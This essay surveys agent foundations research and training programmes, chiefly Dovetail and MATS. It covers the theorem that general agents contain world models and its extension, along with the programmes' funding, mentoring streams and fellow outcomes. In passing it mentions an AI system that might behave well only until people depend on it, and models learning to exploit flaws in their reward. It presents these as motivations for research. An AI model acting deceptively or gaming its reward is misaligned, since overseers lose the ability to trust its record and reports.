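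The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. An action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent can see which state it is in and does not act at random. Each of its goals is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen" followed by "be at the charging station one step later", or several such sequences joined by "or". The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

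For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent.

The proof is a method for working out the probabilities by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. An investigator doesn't know that figure and can't look inside the robot. She gives it this goal:

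- Raise your left arm, then push the door ten times and have it open at most r times, **or**
- raise your right arm, then push the door ten times and have it open more than r times.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which arm to raise. When r is 2, the left-arm option succeeds with probability 0.38 and the right-arm option with probability 0.62, so a perfect robot raises its right arm. When r is 3, the chances are 0.65 and 0.35, so it raises its left arm. The investigator sees the switch at 3 and estimates that the door opens 3 times in 10. She can repeat this for every state, action and outcome until she has a model of the whole environment.

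A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place. If δ is 0.4, it is allowed to raise its left arm when r is 2, because 0.38 is more than 60 per cent of 0.62, and the estimate would then be 0.2. With more pushes, such mistakes become smaller relative to the total. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues' bound is:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

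Fifty pushes require a goal of depth 101, since each push uses two subgoals and raising an arm uses one. With δ at 0.1, the estimate for the door is then off by at most 0.07. Making the error ten times smaller requires goals about a hundred times as deep. The bound is weak for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the error could be nearly 0.005 with the same goals, almost five times the true probability.

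Depth also matters because nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, as Richens and colleagues also proved. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not by how much. The main theorem proves only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Real agents will not meet the competence condition for every goal. The researchers therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which is encouraging, though the environment was tiny.

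A bigger weakness is that the goals in the proof amount to bets on the probabilities the investigator wants to know, so it is not very surprising that an agent which wins them must know the odds. Dovetail's suggested project was to find a more plausible set of goals that leads to the same conclusion.

### Cifuentes's extension

Santiago Cifuentes became a Dovetail fellow in November 2025 and had written a paper by 4 February 2026. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions and simplifies the goals.

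He first allowed the agent to act at random. The robot might now raise its left arm 70 per cent of the time and its right arm otherwise. If one option is much likelier to succeed, a competent robot must still choose it more than half the time, so the investigator looks for the value of r at which the favoured arm changes. This requires δ to be below one half. Exactly one of the two outcomes always happens, so a robot that tossed a fair coin to choose its arm would succeed half the time and its choices would reveal nothing about the door. With k pushes, the error is at most:

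√( 2p(1 − p)L / k ) + 2L / (3k) + 1 / k, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For the door, with 50 pushes and δ = 0.1, that comes to about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for the robot that never acts at random. An agent can therefore hide some, but not all, of what it knows by randomising.

Cifuentes then showed that the same bound holds when the agent sees only part of its environment, and even when every state looks identical and the agent may never know where it is. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it as many times as necessary, whether or not it realises it has done so. It only has to make the right choice at the first step, which requires knowing the odds.

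Cifuentes acknowledges how much the result depends on how the goals are defined. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The extension is correct, but it makes it easier to see how artificial the original goals are.

His third result comes closer to what Dovetail asked for. The original proof uses goals with a huge number of alternatives, because it counts every order in which the door could open and stay shut. Cifuentes's goals are still bets on the odds, but they are much simpler, with only two alternatives at a time. For example, the investigator can ask the robot to bet either on the door opening once or on it staying shut three times in a row. If the door opens 30 per cent of the time, the chances are 0.30 and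 0.34, so a perfect robot bets on the door staying shut. If the second option is four times in a row, its chance drops to 0.24 and the robot bets on the door opening. Those two choices show that the true figure is between 0.276 and 0.318. For agents that don't act at random, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√n.

Researchers outside Dovetail are working on the same weaknesses. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) contains selection theorems for agents that perform well on average across a family of prediction tasks. Average performance is closer to how people evaluate real systems than a guarantee for every goal is.

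### Did longer funding bring results?

Cifuentes finished his paper within about three months, so a year's funding can't explain it. He started with a published theorem, a proof he could adapt and a clear list of assumptions to remove. Altair believes that agent foundations research takes longer than three months to produce anything useful. That may be true of open-ended problems but not of extensions like this one. One paper isn't enough to tell, especially since some people arrive much better prepared than others.

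At least seven fellows joined that winter's cohort, more than the four to six Dovetail had advertised for. Most of the others produced work like that of the first round. According to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, Léo Cymbalista introduced computational mechanics and Guillermo Martin spoke on the "reward hypothesis", the claim that any goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. Winter Cross had a result on the agent structure problem, which modelled agents as simple machines with a finite number of internal states and showed that those meeting certain standards of robustness must share a structural feature. Another copy of the announcement, *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*, links to a paper only for Cifuentes's talk. Altair had regretted not asking the first fellows to present their projects to one another, so the talks were an improvement.

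Harwood is the clearest example of a career that came out of Dovetail. He discovered agent foundations through AI Safety Camp in January 2024, and by 2025 he was leading the fellowship with Altair and holding its ARIA grant. The other three first-round fellows were still students when they joined, so it is still early to judge their careers. Of the winter fellows, Cymbalista is a physics undergraduate moving into theoretical AI safety, and Margot Stakenborg, who trained in physics and the philosophy of physics, is moving into the conceptual side of interpretability.

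## Agent foundations streams in MATS

MATS began as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and its name stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars. It now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, and most fellows do empirical work. Its largest cohort so far, in summer 2026, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. That is more than twice as many fellows as PIBBSS had in its first three years combined.

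### How the programme works

Applicants for autumn 2026 filled in a general form and chose from seven tracks, including Empirical, Theory and Biosecurity. They then applied to particular streams and took tests for their track. Mentors could add their own tests before the final interviews. The main programme ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, and MATS gave each fellow $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, housing, meals and travel.

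MATS chooses mentors first and lets them pick their fellows. In their review of the winter 2023–24 programme, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that 15 per cent of 429 applicants got in, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent. Some entry questions were very specialised. David Dalrymple, who set out the ARIA funding area behind Dovetail's grant, asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a model of a process that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance.

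The typical fellow that winter had about two hours a week of their mentor's time. A MATS research manager also asked how the project was going and what was holding it up. Halfway through, every fellow had to submit a plan stating which danger from AI their project addressed and how the work would reduce it. aysja might have found this requirement premature for theorists.

Fellows can apply for an extension to continue their projects. In 2024 the extension lasted four months, and acceptance depended on the mentor's endorsement, the quality of the research plan and outside funding. By autumn 2026, according to MATS, over 80 per cent of fellows were receiving an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month.

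### Why theory is a small part of it

At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, 52 per cent of the talks fellows gave were about interpretability. MATS thought this was too much and planned to make room for more work on evaluating and controlling AI systems, not more theory.

MATS has not said explicitly why theory makes up the share it does. Its selection criteria could favour theorists, since Rocket and colleagues say MATS considers whether a mentor's agenda could "catalyze a paradigm shift, if necessary". MATS also asks trusted experts about each mentor and estimates how much the agenda would reduce catastrophic risk. But the number of places depends on funding, which depends partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors. If large funders are losing interest in agent foundations, as Kidd observed, a programme that relies on them has a reason to choose mentors in other areas.

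The main funder of MATS is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It gave $1,538,000 for the third cohort and $1,240,840 for the fourth, then $2,641,368 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. It recommended another $2,381,609 in May 2024 (Open Philanthropy, 2024) and added $3,382,029 in June, bringing the total of these grants to about $11.2 million. It describes MATS as offering mentorship in "AI alignment, interpretability, and governance" and earmarks none of the money for theory.

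By late 2024, smaller donors giving through the funding site Manifund had paid for about 11 additional MATS fellows, and MATS said that having several sources of money allowed "further research diversity". An extra place cost about $22,400 in winter 2023–24, but Kidd later put the figure at $40,800. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for MATS and $258,000 for the research of John Wentworth, a former MATS mentor.

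### Wentworth's workshops

Wentworth works on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds would settle on many of the same concepts. In late 2022 he ran six weeks of online workshops for his MATS fellows, four days a week, usually for about an hour. Rohan, a participant, described the workshops day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. Most of the exercises were for practising general research skills, with separate weeks for experiments, writing, theory and strategy.

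One exercise asked fellows to imagine a computer on a USB stick that finishes any program within microseconds. They had to write a program for it that solved a hard problem, such as taking a complete physical description of a bacterium and working out what goals it has, if any. With unlimited computing power, anything that still stops them from writing the program must be a gap in understanding. A fellow could simulate the bacterium perfectly and still not know what to look for, because nobody has a good definition of a goal. Fellows could leave parts of the program unwritten, but were encouraged to work out the inputs and outputs of those parts. Rohan couldn't think how to begin, so he never reached the obstacles that the exercise was meant to reveal.

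He got more from an exercise on boundaries. A cell has a membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and some researchers hope that a general definition of such boundaries could help keep an AI system from interfering with people. Groups of two or three had about ten minutes to write a mathematical definition. Everyone then looked for mistakes in one group's version. It used the concept of control, so they tried to define that too. Finally, they asked what would go wrong if someone relied on the result to confine an AI.

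Later that week the fellows had to make a conjecture about concepts like these and prove it. Rohan found the task exciting but couldn't come up with a suitable conjecture. Wentworth commented that this was the one workshop he had seriously got wrong, and that he should have stressed that a conjecture needs some assumed properties and others that follow from them. Many fellows had turned an intuition into a definition and stopped there. A definition of a boundary, for example, leaves nothing to prove until it is used in a conjecture such as "an agent with an intact boundary keeps its goals".

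The experiments went worse. Rohan and some others didn't get far in analysing a small neural network they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. He came away from the six weeks preferring theory and writing to experiment. Another participant had struggled with the same exercises, and Wentworth agreed that many of the exercises needed more time.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic streams

Vanessa Kosoy's streams were for people who could already do mathematical research. She wanted fellows who had proved difficult original theorems and had practice turning vague ideas into rigorous problems. MATS asked her applicants to solve a set of mathematical problems.

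Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that are approximately rational but have limited computing power. Learning theory studies how much experience a learner needs to do nearly as well as the best strategy available to it. Kosoy wants guarantees of this kind for agents in general, so that researchers can analyse threats from AI and proposed solutions more precisely.

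An agent is much smaller than the world it lives in, so none of its hypotheses about the world will be exactly right. Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets an agent learn what it can, keep a range of probabilities for what it can't, and prepare for the worst case within that range. Suppose the agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 40 and 70 per cent of the time, and is offered a bet that costs 50p and pays £1 on heads. In the worst case heads has a 40 per cent chance and the agent loses 10p on average, so it declines. It also declines the same bet on tails, where the worst case is an average loss of 20p. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to settle on one probability for heads, and unless that is exactly 50 per cent, it will want one of the two bets.

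Kosoy held a one-hour group video call each week, answered written questions and gave detailed feedback on drafts. Wentworth's workshops involved much more teaching time, but a mathematician who can already prove theorems mainly needs to learn the subject. Kosoy put recordings of her lectures to her winter 2024 fellows on YouTube, so people outside MATS can use them alongside her reading list. The MATS description of the stream also linked to a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism, so applicants could read the objections before committing.

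### Demski's stream on trust

Abram Demski, who lost his job when MIRI gave up agent foundations, led a stream in the autumn 2026 programme. He asked when one reasoner with limited time and computing power should come to trust another. The practical aim is to find conditions under which people can justifiably trust an AI system.

Probability theory has a simple formal version of trust. Ann trusts Ben about the weather if she puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent when she learns that he does. She might have good grounds for this if it has rained on about 70 per cent of the days when Ben gave that figure. But she would have much less reason to trust an AI system that might behave well only until people depend on it, because its record comes from a time when it had something to gain by being accurate. Ann also can't check all of its reasoning, since she has less time and computing power than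 it does. A useful theorem would have to give her grounds for trust despite both problems.

Each fellow met Demski alone for an hour every week and attended a two-hour group meeting, which outside collaborators might join. Fellows were to agree on a project by the second week. Demski described a fellow's suitability as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". He said a strong philosopher who knew no mathematics would likely struggle with proofs but could still be acceptable, although the formula taken literally would exclude them. A strong mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which theorems are worth proving.

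Demski's stream has the most one-on-one contact of the three. It also leaves the choice of problem open, which is a risk in a ten-week programme, as Altair found in Dovetail's first round.

### The Theory track

Demski's stream was in the Theory track, which MATS describes as being for problems that will still matter when AI systems are far more capable. The reasoning is that experiments on current models, however many are run, may not settle questions about agency, optimisation and trust. MATS wanted mathematically mature people who could direct their own work and accept that finding the right formalism is part of the problem. They could come from mathematics, physics, philosophy or economics, and MATS cared more about formal work it could read than about degrees.

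Agent foundations is only part of the track. Besides Demski's, one stream looks for a theory of intelligence that covers agents which model, threaten or merge with one another. Most of the others are about neural networks or have a different subject altogether:

- The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, wants to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does.
- Adam Shai, the former PIBBSS affiliate, and a colleague study how language models represent their beliefs about what comes next.
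- Another stream uses simplified models to explain why training goes wrong, for example when a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward.
- A philosophical stream asks what makes something a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake, and how anyone could tell whether an AI system is one.

Some of this work includes experiments. For instance, a stream on how AI systems could prove their answers correct often pairs a theorem with a test on real models.

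MATS says that theory "typically" has longer time horizons than empirical work, and expects many fellows to keep refining their results after the programme. Yet theorists get the same ten weeks as other fellows and must produce something concrete by the end, such as a paper, a formal result or a conceptual write-up. The extension therefore matters more to them than the main programme. An extension of 6 to 12 months brings their total to between 8 and 14 months, which now overlaps with the 12 to 24 months that Kidd thought a Connector needs. MATS doesn't say whether theorists receive extensions as often as other fellows.

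### Two attempts at something different

In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (February 2025) proposed her own programme for two to four people, mostly doctoral students and postdocs. It would have run from the end of May to the end of August, mainly online, with a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. Applicants had to pass a mathematics test.

Three months is hardly longer than the MATS main programme. The bigger difference was that Kosoy hoped to create longer-term research positions afterwards and would have considered the best fellows for them first. Each fellow would have chosen a project from her list, which typically meant explaining an existing idea in her agenda more rigorously and perhaps proving some basic results about it. A newcomer can finish a project like that in a summer, and the next researcher can build on it.

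Interest was modest. The programme required proven research skill and commitment to one agenda, which probably left few candidates. Kosoy asked people why they had decided against applying. One reader had wanted to see the list of projects before spending time on an application, so Kosoy added examples. She then cancelled the programme for lack of funding, before anyone could find out how well the format worked, and told those who wanted her as a mentor to consider PIBBSS.

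In August 2026, MATS announced a more expensive programme, a Residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year. It has three tracks. Bridge is for experienced researchers moving into AI safety from other fields, Anchor offers a two-year staff post with an independent agenda, and Incubation supports people founding a new agenda or organisation. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* lists pay of $155,000 to $285,000 a year and a progress review about every 12 weeks. Residents can ask advisers for help but keep control of their research.

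The case for the Residency is that foundational problems take "years, not weeks", and MATS wants residents to take risks even if a project doesn't reach its original goal. That would suit a theorist well, but the listed priorities are mostly about checking and overseeing AI systems. The priority closest to agent foundations is making single-agent and multi-agent systems safe "from first principles". Residents must already have a substantial body of work, so the Residency can keep a trained theorist in the field but can't replace a first apprenticeship. The first residents start in early 2027.

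### What became of the fellows

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed fellows from its first four programmes, and 72 (46 per cent) responded. Of these, 78 per cent were working on alignment, with 49 per cent in jobs or internships and 29 per cent doing independent research. Sixty-eight per cent had published alignment research during or after MATS, most often as a post on LessWrong. Most respondents thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS.

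Like Clay's count, the survey probably missed more of those who had left the field, so the 78 per cent is likely too high. About 56 of roughly 157 former fellows told the survey they worked on alignment. If none of those who didn't respond worked on alignment, the true share would be 36 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 90 per cent. The survey alone can't narrow that range much. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each former fellow worked, which should give a better figure. Kidd has since reported that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 work on AI safety, but did not explain how MATS arrived at the number.

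MATS was more open about failures in its review of the spring 2024 extension. The review covered 36 fellows, 18 of whom answered a follow-up about five months after the extension ended. Of those 18, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety, but 17 per cent, or three people, had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. About 75 per cent had published something. Almost all said they had wanted the extension because they were only starting to make progress when the ten-week main programme ended. MATS had already selected these fellows twice, so those who went home after the main programme may have fared worse.

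By August 2026 MATS had supported over 630 researchers, who had co-authored more than 215 papers with over 17,000 citations. Later figures from MATS are 220 papers and 19,000 citations. Neither these totals nor the two surveys separate fellows by stream, so they can't show how theorists fared. Paper counts also leave out the forum posts where agent foundations researchers publish much of their work.

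The evidence about individual streams is thinner. Kosoy's fellows from winter 2022 wrote several posts on her agenda, and one of them later took a long-term position working on it. She thought the cohort's most impressive work was a piece still unpublished a year later. One hire is a good result for a small stream in a field with so few jobs, though Kosoy, who reported it, was also the mentor. MATS credits its fellows with helping to formalise natural abstractions, Wentworth's subject, but doesn't name them. Rohan never finished the explainer he was supposed to publish during the workshops, and at the end he was still unsure how to divide his time between learning and research. Demski's autumn fellows finished on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to judge their work.

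Other former fellows have built organisations for mathematical research on AI, including Timaeus, Simplex and Resolution. Most of that research is about how neural networks learn, but Altair and Dovetail study agents in general.

Several answers to the 2024 survey show how hard it is to stay in theory. One former fellow said that without MATS they would probably have spent some time on agent foundations, so the programme may have drawn them away from the field. Another had applied for AI safety jobs for years and now found short-term grants too stressful. A third had a job that a theorist might hope for, doing what they called "prosaic agent foundations" with MIRI's Agent Foundations team, but the team has since left MIRI.
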